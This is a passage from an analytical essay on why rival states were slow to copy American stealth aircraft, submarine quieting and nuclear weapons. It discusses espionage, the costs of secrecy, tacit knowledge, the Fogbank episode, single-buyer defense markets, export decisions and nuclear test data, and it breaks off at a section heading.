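Secrecy about performance mainly protects a weapon from countermeasures. It does less to prevent copying, which requires the weapon's detailed design and the methods of making it. A rival who learned the B-2's exact radar cross-section would still have to work out how to achieve it. John Walker's spying on the US Navy had a similar limit.

### How much time theft saved China

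Chinese hackers broke into Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and took about 50 terabytes of data, including designs of American stealth fighters, according to a passage by Gilli and Gilli quoted in The Aviationist's *Let’s Talk About Reports That China Used Stolen U.S. Military Technology* (2023). In March 2016 a Chinese national, Su Bin, pleaded guilty to a years-long conspiracy to steal data on American military aircraft, as Sandboxx's *The man who stole America’s stealth fighter secrets for China* recounts.

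American officials have described the F-35 losses as less complete. Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, told a Senate subcommittee in June 2013 that he was confident the classified material was well protected but not at all confident about the unclassified material. He said the theft would "reduce the costs and lead time of our adversaries", according to Breaking Defense's *Top Official Admits F-35 Stealth Fighter Secrets Stolen* (2013), but he did not say how many years it would save them. ABC News Radio's *Defense Official Calls F-35 Plans Compromised by Cyber-Theft a ‘Major Problem’* (2013) reported that he worried more about the theft helping other countries design their next aircraft sooner than about it exposing a particular weakness in the F-35.

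China's J-31, which resembles the F-35, first flew in 2012, three years after a breach that The Fiscal Times' *How China Is Catching Up on Stealth Technology with a Knockoff F-35* attributes to suspected Chinese hackers. Lockheed had built Have Blue in 20 months, so three years was long enough for stolen data to influence a prototype. But the J-35, which China developed from the J-31, was still in low-rate production 16 years after the breach.

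In CSIS's *Does China's New J-20 Stealth Fighter Have American Technology?*, written soon after the J-20 appeared in 2011, James Lewis argued that theft mattered more. Aviation experts were surprised that China had developed such an advanced aircraft so quickly. Lewis pointed to the F-117 wreckage and to an allegation that hackers had taken files on stealth from a Navy research site in California about ten years earlier. He thought that together these could have given China a significant boost, but acknowledged that he could not tell from the data whether they had. He also suspected espionage because China had quieted its submarines in about half the time the superpowers took. But Carlson's later comparison of Chinese and Soviet submarines shows China improving no faster than the Soviets had.

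Gilli and Gilli take China's slow progress after the thefts as evidence that even good blueprints are not enough to copy a modern fighter. But if Kendall was right that the classified designs were safe, China may have been slow partly because it never got the most useful ones, which would mean that secrecy about design was still working. The size of the theft doesn't help decide between these explanations, because 50 terabytes could hold a complete aircraft design or a great many maintenance records.

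Noshir Gowadia's case is better documented because it went to trial. He worked at Northrop from 1968 to 1986 and helped develop the B-2's propulsion system and stealth features. Between July 2003 and June 2005 he made six trips to China to help design an exhaust nozzle that would make a cruise missile harder for heat-seeking missiles to detect, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Hawaii Man Sentenced to 32 Years in Prison for Providing Defense Information*. He also disclosed the range at which infrared missiles could lock on to the B-2. China paid him at least $110,000, which prosecutors said he needed for a $15,000-a-month mortgage.

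Lawyers for a former B-2 engineer argued that he had given China only unclassified information, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Former B-2 engineer gets 32 years for selling secrets to China* (2011). AFOSI, the Air Force's investigative service, reported that the jury convicted him on 14 counts and acquitted him of three other charges of passing on information.

Gowadia probably helped China more than stolen files could have, at least with the nozzle. He drew up a design, helped test it, analyzed the results and evaluated a revised version, so Chinese engineers could bring him problems as they arose. An experienced adviser is especially useful where theory is a poor guide, because he can save a rival from repeating trials that already failed. The CIA predicted in 1984 that foreign technology would help Soviet work on radar-absorbing materials, because much of the progress in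 that field came from trial and error.

Nobody has published an estimate of how many years Gowadia or the F-35 thefts saved China. The US attorney in Gowadia's case said the full damage might never be known. Soviet scientists later described their work on the atomic bomb, which lets historians estimate that Klaus Fuchs and other spies saved them about two years. Chinese engineers have given no comparable account. Gowadia's nozzle was for a cruise missile, and there is no public evidence that it helped the J-20.

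### What secrecy cost

Security added perhaps 15 percent to the cost of the B-2, according to Westwick. Collier puts the cost of the program at $44.7 billion for 20 aircraft. If the 15 percent applied to the whole program, security cost almost $6 billion, about the cost of two or three of the bombers. Each high-level clearance could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take months, during which the companies paid employees who could not yet work on stealth.

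Secrecy also slowed some of the work on stealth aircraft. Westwick credits Lockheed and Northrop with keeping designers and production workers in constant contact, so that a machinist could tell a designer a part was impossible to make. On the B-2, however, classification put a barrier between the two groups. Classification also hindered American intelligence analysts, who in 1984 needed 25 new clearances to study how stealth would fare against Soviet defenses. Richelson found that a Top Secret estimate from 1985 used a drawing of a stealth aircraft copied from Aviation Week, and the drawing was badly wrong. The Air Force may have been withholding information about stealth from the analysts who were supposed to judge the Soviet response.

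Congress had little chance to check the spending. According to Collier, only eight members knew about the stealth programs at first. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger resisted releasing the B-2's costs until the House Armed Services Committee pressed him in 1986. Outsiders also had trouble checking how well the aircraft worked. In 1997 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that F-117 bombs had hit their targets 41 to 60 percent of the time in the Gulf War. The Pentagon had claimed 80 percent. Rich wrote that the government should not "hide behind secrecy as a means to cover up mistakes".

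Westwick thinks secrecy helped Lockheed build the F-117 quickly, because few auditors and procurement officers oversaw the work. But secrecy did not guarantee speed. The B-2 was at least as secret, yet it took 16 years from contract to service and cost far more than planned. The comparison is imperfect, because the B-2 was a larger and harder project.

A hidden weapon also cannot deter anyone. Reagan's science adviser complained that there was "no deterrence in a black program", meaning one the government does not acknowledge. Secrecy could keep a finished weapon from being used. The Air Force nearly sent F-117s to attack Libya in 1986, but Defense Secretary Weinberger was reluctant to reveal that they existed.

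The Pentagon could have avoided some of these problems without revealing its most important secrets. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel on scientific secrecy urged the government to "build high walls around narrow areas". Brown had come close to this approach in 1980, when he told reporters that stealth would work against any air defenses the Soviets could deploy that decade, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Invisible Airplane Issue*. His statement gave Soviet leaders a reason to worry about stealth without revealing how to build it.

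## Tacit knowledge in factories, shipyards and laboratories

A rival that steals a weapon's drawings may still be unable to build it, because it may lack tacit knowledge, the skill and judgment that people acquire by practice and cannot fully write down. Dennis traces the idea to Michael Polanyi, a chemist in mid-20th-century Britain, who observed that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, most people can ride a bicycle but can't explain how they keep their balance, so children learn by watching their parents and practicing.

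Secret knowledge, unlike tacit knowledge, can be fully written down. An owner may keep a coating recipe secret, but a spy who photographs it has the whole recipe. Complexity is also distinct from tacit knowledge because it is a property of the product, not of the people who make it. A complex aircraft would be hard to build even from perfect instructions, which is largely how Gilli and Gilli explain China's slow progress with stealth fighters.

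A rival can overcome secrecy by getting the documents. If it lacks tacit knowledge, it has to hire people who have done the work or give its own people time to practice. A complex weapon requires large teams and test facilities, and a hired expert can help only with the parts he or she knows. Modern weapons usually involve secrecy, tacit knowledge and complexity together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes to a delay.

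Cyclotrons, early machines for smashing atoms, are a simpler example because their inventor, Ernest Lawrence, did not keep them secret. His group at Berkeley published many papers about them in the 1930s. Yet according to Dennis, physicists elsewhere often could not build one without help from one of Lawrence's students. Even Merle Tuve, among the best experimental physicists of the decade, brought in a Berkeley graduate when he decided to build a cyclotron in Washington.

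### MacKenzie and Spinardi on uninventing the bomb

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied this idea to nuclear weapons in a 1995 article, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). They argued that the bomb could perhaps be uninvented, which most experts thought impossible because too many people had written down how it works. Written knowledge might not be enough to build one. If building a bomb also takes skills that pass only from person to person, those skills could die out once everyone stopped using them for, say, two generations. A government could still build a bomb after that, but it would have to reinvent much of the work instead of copying it.

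Some of the evidence that tacit skills matter came from interviews with nearly 50 current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. Designers said they relied on judgment that went beyond any document or computer program. One had tried to write a classified textbook on weapon design but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic". A newcomer with a good physics background took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. By one estimate, the United States had only about 50 good designers in the late 1980s.

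The weapon factories also relied on judgment. Parts picked up small nicks and scratches, and discarding every damaged part would have cost too much, so the plants asked designers which defects mattered. In the late 1980s, designers at the Livermore laboratory in California handled 150 to 200 such requests a month for each weapon system. In one bonding process, workers judged by eye whether a metal surface was clean, because no instrument they tried did it as well.

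Many designers opposed a ban on nuclear testing, so they had a reason to stress that their work took judgment that new designers could learn only by testing. But the minority who favored a ban did not deny that tacit knowledge mattered, and neither did the laboratories' computer specialists, who had the most to gain from saying that a program could replace it.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also pointed out that the first bomb's planners had badly underestimated the work. In 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory, thought that three experienced theorists and about as many younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. The physicists had expected bomb design to be easy once they had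 the nuclear material, but they ran into many practical problems with metalwork, conventional explosives and electrical equipment.

Tacit knowledge can't account for all of this growth. Los Alamos also took on plutonium purification, which needed more people regardless of their skill. In July 1944 it abandoned one of its bomb designs because plutonium from reactors behaved differently from the tiny samples studied earlier. The designers had lacked a fact that anyone could write down in a sentence once it had been measured.

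MacKenzie and Spinardi also compared the countries that developed nuclear weapons after the United States. If written knowledge were enough, these countries should have needed much less time than the Americans, especially if they had an earlier design to copy.

| Country | Program began | First test | Years | Significant contact with earlier designers | Tried to copy an earlier bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
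| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | no | no |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | no | yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | yes | yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | no | no sign of it |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | no | no sign of it |
| India | about 1964 | 1974 | about 10 | unclear | unclear |

None of them was faster. Britain sent more than 20 people to Los Alamos during the war, and they later wrote a manual from memory, hoping it would save them from repeating the work done there. They could list the bomb's components but did not always know how to make them. In 1944 British planners expected to need fewer than 400 staff for both reactors and weapons. By early 1952 the program had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working on weapons.

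Pakistan reportedly received a complete, tested nuclear weapon design from China, yet took several years to master an important part of it. One American official remarked that having a cookbook "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try". In the Soviet Union, officials asked Yulii Khariton why he wanted as many as 70 people for his design laboratory, and he eventually needed many times that number.

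The dates are weaker evidence than they seem because almost every country also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, which usually took far more money and people than designing the bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledged this and declined to estimate how long design alone would take.

Livermore is the exception, because it could use the existing American supply. When it opened in September 1952, staff with the right clearances could read everything Los Alamos had written. Its first two tests, in the spring of 1953, failed, and it had no success until March 1955. But Livermore deliberately chose designs unlike those of Los Alamos, so its failures are weak evidence of how hard copying is. All the countries in the table seem to have succeeded on their first test.

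MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore qualified their conclusion. A government starting again would know that a bomb was possible and could draw on related skills from nuclear power and conventional explosives. It might also find an easier way to build a crude weapon. They compared the need for tacit knowledge to friction, because it would slow rebuilding and give other countries more time to notice. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, similarly treats the loss of tacit knowledge as one part of taking apart a weapons complex, along with its materials and institutions.

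### Coatings, titanium and submarine yards

Workers at Lockheed and Northrop had to handle radar-absorbing materials whose properties changed with temperature, pressure and humidity. Westwick reports that a Lockheed shop-floor manager said it was as if the materials had a metabolism. A procedure that worked on a dry day might fail on a damp one unless somebody noticed and adjusted it. The workers also had to learn how to make the F-117's flat panels and the B-2's curves to tighter tolerances than any earlier aircraft had needed.

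Small errors in a stealth aircraft's surface matter because the rest of the aircraft reflects so little. A badly fitted panel that adds 0.0001 square meters to the radar cross-section would be negligible on an ordinary aircraft with a cross-section of 1 square meter. On an aircraft designed for 0.0001 square meters, the same panel would double the cross-section, and by the fourth-root rule a radar would detect the aircraft from 19 percent farther away.

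Engineers could replace some of this tacit skill with measurements and better machines. They could measure how a coating behaves at each humidity and put the results in a table, and a better machine could cut panels more accurately without a more skilled machinist. Tacit knowledge was probably most important early on, before anyone had made those measurements.

Kelly Johnson, who founded Lockheed's Skunk Works, claimed that the Soviets could not have built the SR-71, a titanium reconnaissance aircraft, even from its blueprints, because they could not cut, shape and weld titanium. Nobody tested this, and Johnson was praising his own company's work. The Soviets later welded whole submarine hulls from titanium, including those of the Sierra class. Working thick hull plates is different from working thin aircraft skins, but the Soviets evidently could learn to work the metal when they wanted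 to.

For submarines, Westwick stresses quality control. The US Navy found that a submarine designed to be very quiet would still be noisy if the shipyard built it carelessly, and Soviet yards apparently struggled to enforce the necessary standard. The Navy's Robert Morse similarly told Congress in 1965 that the American lead came from attention to every mounting and pipe. But enforcing a standard depends partly on management, because a yard whose managers accept sloppy work to meet a deadline will build noisy submarines however good its welders are.

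### Fogbank

The United States has also had trouble repeating its own work. Fogbank is a material used in some American nuclear warheads. Its composition and purpose are classified. An American plant made it in the 1980s for warheads including the W76, which the Navy's submarines carry. The plant stopped work in the 1990s, and the government later dismantled all of it except a small pilot plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains the warheads, began a program to refurbish the W76 and needed more Fogbank.

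By then almost everyone who knew how to make Fogbank had retired or left, and the agency had kept few records, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors. NNSA recognized the risk and planned to finish a new plant by March 2005, which would leave two years for practice, and to test the process in the pilot plant in the meantime. It also considered a substitute material but decided against it, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. NNSA had itself warned against this assumption in a review after trouble with an earlier warhead.

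The new plant opened about a year late. The construction schedule had been unrealistic, and NNSA and its contractor disagreed about which safety rules applied. NNSA had also stopped work at the pilot plant in 2003 to spend the money on other warheads, then resumed some of it in 2004. In March 2007, NNSA found problems in the final batches of Fogbank. An emergency effort called Code Blue failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead came out in September 2008, a year behind schedule.

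GAO put the extra cost at $69 million. Only $22 million of this went to solving the production problems. Another $23 million went to developing a substitute after all, and $24 million to keeping the warhead assembly plant ready during the delay.

In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), NNSA denied losing the recipe for Fogbank but said that retirements had made it harder to build a new plant. GAO said that the agency had lost the knowledge of how to make the material. The two accounts are easier to reconcile if NNSA had some kind of recipe but nobody who had ever followed it.

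Others, including the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, blamed management. The center criticized a journalist for treating the delay as a sign of fading expertise, and argued that GAO had described a badly run program. GAO's dates support the center to some extent, since the plant opened a year late and the warhead was delayed by almost exactly as long. The plant's late opening explains why NNSA had so little time to find out what was wrong with the batches, but not why they were bad.

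The new Fogbank seems to have lacked an impurity that the original process had left in the material and that it needed to work. According to Historic Mysteries, a popular history website, modern cleaning methods removed the substance that produced the impurity, and the new Fogbank did not work properly until scientists realized this. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* cites a 2009 Los Alamos article, "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained", and summarizes its message as being that the impurity was the key.

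If that account is right, Fogbank is a poor example of tacit knowledge in the usual sense. The original workers apparently did not know that the impurity mattered, so they could not have taught this to an apprentice. They might still have prevented the problem by insisting on the old cleaning process. Once scientists identified the impurity, they could write down how to produce it, and the agency then said the new material was at least as good as the original.

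Better records might have helped. Rocky Flats, the Colorado plant that made most of the plutonium cores in today's American warheads, documented its work in far more detail. *Raiders of the Lost Archive* (Coggeshall, 2020) describes hundreds of boxes of reports, laboratory notebooks and welding procedures in a Denver vault. But even detailed records contain only what somebody thought worth writing down, and the Fogbank workers did not know about the impurity.

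### Objections to the argument

The most obvious objection is that ten countries have built nuclear weapons, counting South Africa, which later gave them up, and several had little help from anyone who had done it before. Dennis accepts this. He thinks a program without tacit knowledge will fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but will probably not stop.

The Soviets acquired all the skills they needed for a first atomic bomb, and built an industry to supply it, in four years. A lack of skills therefore probably explains little of the 34 years before a rival fielded a stealth aircraft, unless aircraft skills are far harder to learn or no rival was seriously trying to learn them.

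Machines can also take over skills that once depended on people. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method for copying DNA. At first, each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Today laboratories buy a machine and train people to use it. The milling machines that Toshiba sold to the Soviets may likewise have provided some of the accuracy that making submarine propellers had required from skilled machinists.

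MacKenzie and Spinardi used Iraq to test whether bought equipment is enough to build a bomb. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had a well-funded nuclear weapons program that had thoroughly collected the published science, obtained relevant computer programs and bought specialized equipment from companies in several Western countries. After roughly 15 years it still had no bomb, and one assessment identified its main weakness as a "lack of skilled personnel". But Israel had bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, which pushed the program toward enriching uranium, a harder route, and Iraq never enriched enough uranium for a bomb. Money and equipment did not guarantee success, but Iraq might still have had no bomb by 1991 even with better-trained designers.

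Computer simulation programs also record some of the designers' knowledge. The designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed did not think the programs captured everything, and they wanted nuclear tests to check them.

Benjamin Sims, a researcher at Los Alamos, argues that how tacit knowledge passes between people depends partly on the newcomer's background. An experienced welder may be able to follow a written procedure that a physicist would find useless, because the welder can fill in what the author left out. MacKenzie and Spinardi mostly describe a chain in which experienced designers train newcomers, so that the skill dies if the chain breaks, but they made a similar point about people who share a technical culture. A country with good shipyards, reactors or aircraft factories may therefore need less personal contact with the leader than a country that has none.

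### Telling missing skill from missing money

The best test of tacit knowledge would give two teams the same documents, equipment and budget, but let only one hire someone who had done the work before. If that team finished much sooner, tacit knowledge would be the likely reason. No two weapons programs come close to matching these conditions. Britain's program was slower than the Soviet one despite its Los Alamos veterans, but it was also much smaller, and other parts of the British government were reluctant to release skilled staff.

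Without such a comparison, the way a program fails gives some indication of what it lacked. If it is short of money or priority, its plants open late and jobs stay unfilled. If it is short of skill, workers with the right plant, materials and instructions still make bad parts, and the share of bad parts falls gradually as they practice. A sudden improvement after a discovery suggests that the workers were missing a fact. In the case of Fogbank, the plant was late and then the workers were apparently missing a fact. The public record contains little sign of slow improvement through practice.

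If a factory stops for several years and then restarts with the same instructions, equipment and funding but new workers, any drop in quality probably comes from losing what the old workers knew. Fogbank showed that changes in materials or cleaning methods have to be ruled out first.

A lack of manufacturing skill is more likely to have held back China's fighter engines, which have lagged behind the rest of the J-20, than its stealth fighters as a whole. But engines are also complex, and the lag could come from engineers still working out how the parts affect each other. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, because nobody outside the program has published how many parts fail inspection or whether that number is falling.

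## A single government buyer and a specialized industry

In most industries, skilled workers can take what they know to a competitor, sometimes in another country. The people who built American stealth aircraft and nuclear submarines had few places to go, because the US government paid for nearly all of the work. Economists call a market with one buyer a monopsony. American defense companies do sell to other governments, but only with the US government's permission.

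### How a single buyer could slow copying

If a company invented a radar-absorbing coating that also improved mobile phones, it would sell the coating to phone makers around the world. Their engineers would study it, and competitors would develop their own versions. After a few years, a foreign air force could probably buy something similar from a company in its own country.

If the coating is useful only on stealth aircraft, the company needs permission to export it, and it doesn't reach other countries in civilian products. A foreign company that worked out how to make the coating could sell it only to a government already building stealth aircraft, so foreign companies have little reason to try. Rivals also have few experienced people to recruit, because few companies do this kind of work. Hubinger (2019), in *Can the F-35 Lightning II Joint Strike Fighter Avoid the Fate*, counts eight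 American companies that led combat aircraft programs in the 1980s and three by the time he wrote.

A weapon with one buyer can still depend on tools that have many, such as the milling machines that Toshiba sold to the Soviets.

### Horowitz on cost and commercial use

The political scientist Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory is a broader explanation of why some military innovations spread faster than others. It holds that the speed depends on how much money and reorganization an innovation demands (Horowitz 2018, *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*). The money depends on the cost of each unit and on whether the underlying technology is commercial or purely military. Reorganization is harder when an innovation changes what a military sees as its main job or threatens its most prestigious officers. For example, Britain invented the aircraft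 carrier in 1918, but its navy was devoted to battleships and at first used carrier aircraft mainly to spot targets for them. The American and Japanese navies turned the carrier into a weapon in its own right.

Railroads let 19th-century armies move and supply large forces, but companies built them to ship goods. Dense networks therefore spread quickly to many countries, and no army could keep an advantage in railroads for long. Horowitz uses stealth as an example of the opposite case because it is expensive, complex and useful only to militaries.

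But Horowitz also calls stealth "an outlier", harder to copy than any other military technology of the past few hundred years. Something unusual about stealth may therefore explain the delay, which makes it weak support for a general theory. The atomic bomb was also expensive and purely military, yet the Soviets tested one four years after the Americans. The theory is better at predicting how many countries will adopt a technology. Only nine have nuclear weapons, and only the United States, China and Russia have built and fielded their own stealth fighters. The theory is less useful for predicting when a superpower will catch up, because a superpower can afford almost anything it wants badly enough.

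Chinese shipbuilding allows a comparison within one industry. Kirchberger (2023), in *China's Submarine Industrial Base*, reports that China's naval shipyards also build commercial ships, which is unusual, and that they modernized partly through joint ventures with Japanese and South Korean companies. Their facilities are now nearly as good as the best in those two countries. Yet China still had trouble with submarine reactors and quieting, which no commercial partner could teach it. Horowitz's theory would predict this, but commercial demand doesn't always help. Kirchberger also lists marine diesel engines, which merchant ships all over the world use, among China's weaknesses.

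The American defense system as a whole may also be hard to copy. From 1983 to the late 2010s, American spending on military research and development never fell below $55 billion a year in 2018 dollars. Until the late 2000s, China's entire defense budget was smaller than American military research and development spending. A rival that raises its budget still can't quickly acquire decades of experience. The US government is legally a single buyer, but the Army, Navy and Air Force compete for money and missions, which gives each a reason to back new weapons. American voters' dislike of casualties also encourages new weapons. The country has attracted foreign engineers, and nonprofit laboratories that work only for the government preserve knowledge of approaches that failed.

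Most of these advantages already existed in the 1950s, but they did not stop the Soviets from building a submarine as quiet as most American ones by the mid-1980s, or China from fielding the J-20. American institutions probably help the United States produce new advances more than they prevent rivals from copying existing ones.

### Which allies the United States let buy

If control over exports protected the American leads, the government's decisions about allies should show how. These have varied a great deal.

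| Technology | Country | American decision |
|---|---|---|
| Submarine reactors | Britain | Shared from 1958 |
| Submarine reactors | France, Italy, the Netherlands, Japan | Refused |
| Submarine quieting | France | Refused |
| Nuclear-powered submarines | Australia | Refused earlier requests, agreed in 2021 |
| F-22 | Japan, Australia, Israel | Congress banned all exports from 1998 |
| F-35 | Britain and many other allies | Sold |
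| F-35 | Saudi Arabia | Approved in September 2026 |

Congress banned F-22 exports by forbidding the government to spend money on approving them. Lawmakers wanted to keep the technology away from hostile countries, according to the Arms Control Association's *Veto Threat Spurs F-22 Cuts*. Japan was the most serious potential buyer, and the Congressional Research Service's *Potential F-22 Raptor Export to Japan* (2009) explains why selling even to a close ally looked risky. Japan would probably have wanted to build some of the aircraft itself, which would have taught its engineers how to make them. Japanese military personnel had also leaked secret data about an American naval weapon system in 2002. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *On F-22s for Japan*, General Norton Schwartz, the head of the Air Force, said that preparing a version that was safe to sell would be very expensive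 because the F-22 wasn't designed for export.

The F-35, by contrast, was multinational from the beginning. Britain contributed about $2 billion to its development, and other partners paid smaller amounts. The planned purchases Hubinger lists total 682 aircraft for foreign countries and 2,443 for the United States, so more than a fifth were to go abroad. The US government kept control of these sales. It negotiates the cost of every F-35 with Lockheed and then agrees on a price with each foreign government. Export versions may lack some features. In 2019 the United States expelled Turkey, which had planned to buy 100 of the aircraft, from the program because it had bought a Russian air-defense system.

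The list of buyers is still growing. Al-Monitor's *US approves sale of 48 F-35 jets to Saudi Arabia* (2026) valued the deal at $24.3 billion and reported that Israeli officials had voiced concern. Israel is now the only Middle Eastern country that flies the F-35.

The United States sold the F-22 to nobody but exported the F-35 widely. China fielded the J-20 twelve years after the F-22, and the J-35 about ten years after the F-35. If exports had given away much of the technology, the second gap should have been much shorter, especially since China's aircraft industry had improved. Two cases are too few to be conclusive, and it is uncertain how the J-35 compares with the F-35, but the F-22 export ban does not seem to have extended the American lead by many years. A country that buys a finished aircraft learns much less about building it than about flying and maintaining it.

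The US Navy guarded its submarines more closely. Britain received American reactor technology from 1958. But the United States turned down several other allies during the Cold War, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Virginia-Class Submarine Program and AUKUS Submarine (Pillar 1) Project* (2026). One official called quieting technology "a jewel the navy will give to no one." The United States helped France design nuclear warheads but refused to help quiet the submarines that carried them.

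France built its own nuclear submarines. When Canada decided in 1987 to buy 10 to 12 nuclear submarines, it considered a British design and a French one. The British design contained technology derived from American reactors, so a sale might have needed American approval. Sharing reactor technology with Britain had given the United States some influence over what Britain could sell, but it had no such influence over France. Canada canceled the project in 1989, before anyone could test how far this influence went.

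Australia's experience shows how much these decisions depend on politics. American officials rejected at least one Australian request for nuclear submarine technology in the 2000s, saying "you are friends, not family". In September 2021 the United States and Britain agreed to help Australia acquire nuclear submarines through the AUKUS partnership. Washington had grown more worried about China, though the technology was no less sensitive. The plan includes the sale of three to five American Virginia-class attack submarines.

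### The Soviet Union was a single buyer too

The Soviet state was the only customer for Soviet weapons and also owned the factories. No Soviet company could sell a submarine abroad on its own initiative, and nobody made a civilian version. If a single buyer were enough to produce a lasting lead, the Soviet Union should have had more such leads.

Having a single government buyer did not stop Soviet technology from going abroad either. After 1991, Russia could no longer afford to keep its weapons industry busy, and foreign orders helped keep factories open. Russia sold China air-defense missiles, fighter engines and diesel submarines, and later the machinery mounts that China copied for its nuclear submarines. According to Kirchberger, Russian designers also helped with China's Type 093 attack submarine and Type 094 missile submarine. She thinks China could now use its political and economic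 influence over Russia to obtain Russia's remaining undersea secrets.

The Soviet Union leased a nuclear submarine to India in 1987, when it could still pay for its own fleet, so money was not its only motive. Analysts think the lease helped India develop its own nuclear submarine. Russia leased India another in 2012 and agreed in 2019 to lease a third. Pakistan asked the United States for a nuclear submarine because India had one, but did not get one.

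A government that controls exports can refuse every customer, but it can also sell. The United States never had to choose between selling its best submarine technology and losing its shipyards. Russia came much closer to that choice, so the size of the American defense budget probably explains much of American restraint.

### Closed aircraft lines and two submarine yards

An industry with one customer is also in trouble when that customer stops buying. The Air Force planned to buy 132 B-2 bombers and ended up with 21. It bought 187 F-22s, about a quarter of the number it had planned. The Navy designed the Seawolf submarine to restore its advantage over the Soviets and meant to build about 30, but stopped after three. All three programs were meant for a war with the Soviet Union, and after it collapsed in 1991 they looked too expensive for the wars the United States expected to fight.

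Cutting an order also makes each remaining aircraft more expensive. Suppose development and tooling cost $20 billion, and each aircraft then costs $100 million to build. If the government buys 750, the full cost is about $127 million each. If it buys 187, the full cost is about $207 million each, which makes the program look worse and makes further cuts more likely. Pentagon officials call this a death spiral. Congress worsened the F-22's death spiral by capping total production costs at $43.4 billion, so any increase in the cost per aircraft reduced the number the Air Force could buy.

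Japanese orders could have kept the F-22 line running after the Air Force stopped buying, as the Congressional Research Service pointed out in 2009, but the export ban prevented them. The F-35 has foreign customers whose orders help keep its factories busy. In October 2026 the Pentagon and Lockheed also agreed on a ten-year framework for 850 F-35s, which should give suppliers steadier work if Congress approves it, according to Satam (2026), in *Pentagon, Lockheed Martin Reach 10-Year Framework Agreement for 850 F-35s*.

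Submarine construction shows how long the damage can last. Only two American shipyards, Electric Boat in Connecticut and Newport News in Virginia, can build nuclear-powered ships. They depend on many thousands of suppliers, and about 70 percent of the critical ones are the only source of what they make. The Navy bought few attack submarines in the 1990s. It began ordering two Virginia-class boats a year in 2011, and the yards came close to that rate, building about 1.9 a year for roughly three years. After the pandemic, output fell to between 1.1 and 1.2 a year. The Navy blamed a shortage of workers, late parts and work that wasn't done right the first time, and admitted that it had underestimated how hard it would be to expand after years of low production.

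The Navy wants 66 attack submarines, and it had 49 at the start of fiscal year 2026. A Virginia-class boat lasts about 33 years, so building two a year would eventually sustain a fleet of 66, while building 1.2 a year would sustain about 40. The Navy needs 2.33 a year to also replace the boats it sells to Australia and clear its backlog.

In 2023 the Navy expected to reach two Virginia-class submarines a year by 2028. It now expects to build two Virginias and one Columbia-class missile submarine a year by around 2032, according to Willett (2026), in *US Navy's 'Sub Tsar' Unveils Four-Pillar Plan to Accelerate Submarine Deliveries*. Vice Admiral Rob Gaucher, who runs the submarine programs, hopes to reach that rate by 2031. The two classes compete for the same workers and space. To speed up production, Gaucher has banned most design changes to the Virginia class, with exceptions for safety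 and for problems such as a sudden increase in noise.

Submarine production shows signs of improvement. Work on new submarines rose from 22 million hours in 2025 to nearly 29 million in 2026, according to Gossrow (2026), in *U.S. Submarine Industrial Base Cuts Delays by 40%*. The Navy commissioned two Virginias in early 2026 and in November expected two more within two months. Four deliveries in 14 months would exceed two a year, but the hours are probably a better sign of the yards' pace because delayed boats can arrive close together. In July the government signed contracts worth $76.6 billion for 14 submarines, and it has spent billions more on the yards and suppliers. GAO has recommended that the Pentagon work out what the whole expansion will cost and how long it will take.

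China's shipyards are less exposed to this problem. Some have earned as much as 90 percent of their revenue from commercial orders, according to Kirchberger, so they can keep many of their workers employed when the navy buys less. But welders who work on merchant ships get little practice in building quiet submarines.

### What monopsony adds to cost and military use

High cost and a lack of civilian uses would have slowed the spread of stealth and submarine quieting even if several governments had been free to buy from American companies. Being the only buyer gave the US government a veto over exports, but the histories of the F-22 and F-35 suggest that the veto delayed China very little. Relying on one buyer also made the American industry smaller and easier to damage.

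Having a single buyer may have mattered more in rival countries than in the United States. When a technology has many possible customers, a company can develop it even if its government isn't interested. When the Soviet military showed no interest in Ufimtsev's theory, his institute had no other customer to fund stealth aircraft. Stalin's early indifference held back the Soviet atomic bomb in the same way. With only one possible buyer, a few officials who misjudged a technology could delay it for decades.

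## Nuclear test data under a testing moratorium

The United States also has measurements from more than 1,000 nuclear explosions, an advantage that rivals cannot match by spending more. It stopped testing in 1992, and by 1996 Russia, Britain, France and China had stopped too. As long as no country resumes testing, the United States will have the most data because it ran the most tests.

### How designers use old tests

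Designers use a computer program, called a code, to predict how a warhead will behave. It divides the explosion into very short time steps and calculates each from the one before. Some of the physics is too complicated to calculate exactly, so codes contain approximations with numbers that designers can adjust. Designers run the code on a previously tested device and adjust the numbers until the output matches the measurements. Then they check whether the code also predicts the results of other tests.

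Checking a weapon simulation code requires data from many tests. Suppose a code has three adjustable numbers. With only three measurements, designers can usually find settings that fit all of them even if the code has the physics wrong. With 30, they can use three to set the numbers and compare the code's predictions with the other 27. Even if the predictions match, designers can trust the code only for devices similar to those tested.

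Weather forecasters can check their models against new weather every day. American weapon designers got their last full-scale measurement on September 23, 1992.

The old tests covered many designs, which helps today's weapon designers. McNamara (2002), in *Representing Time*, an anthropological study of Los Alamos, found that the laboratory's staff had gained confidence in their understanding by trying new ideas and seeing each new device work, rather than by exploding the same warhead repeatedly and counting failures.

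### What the test counts show

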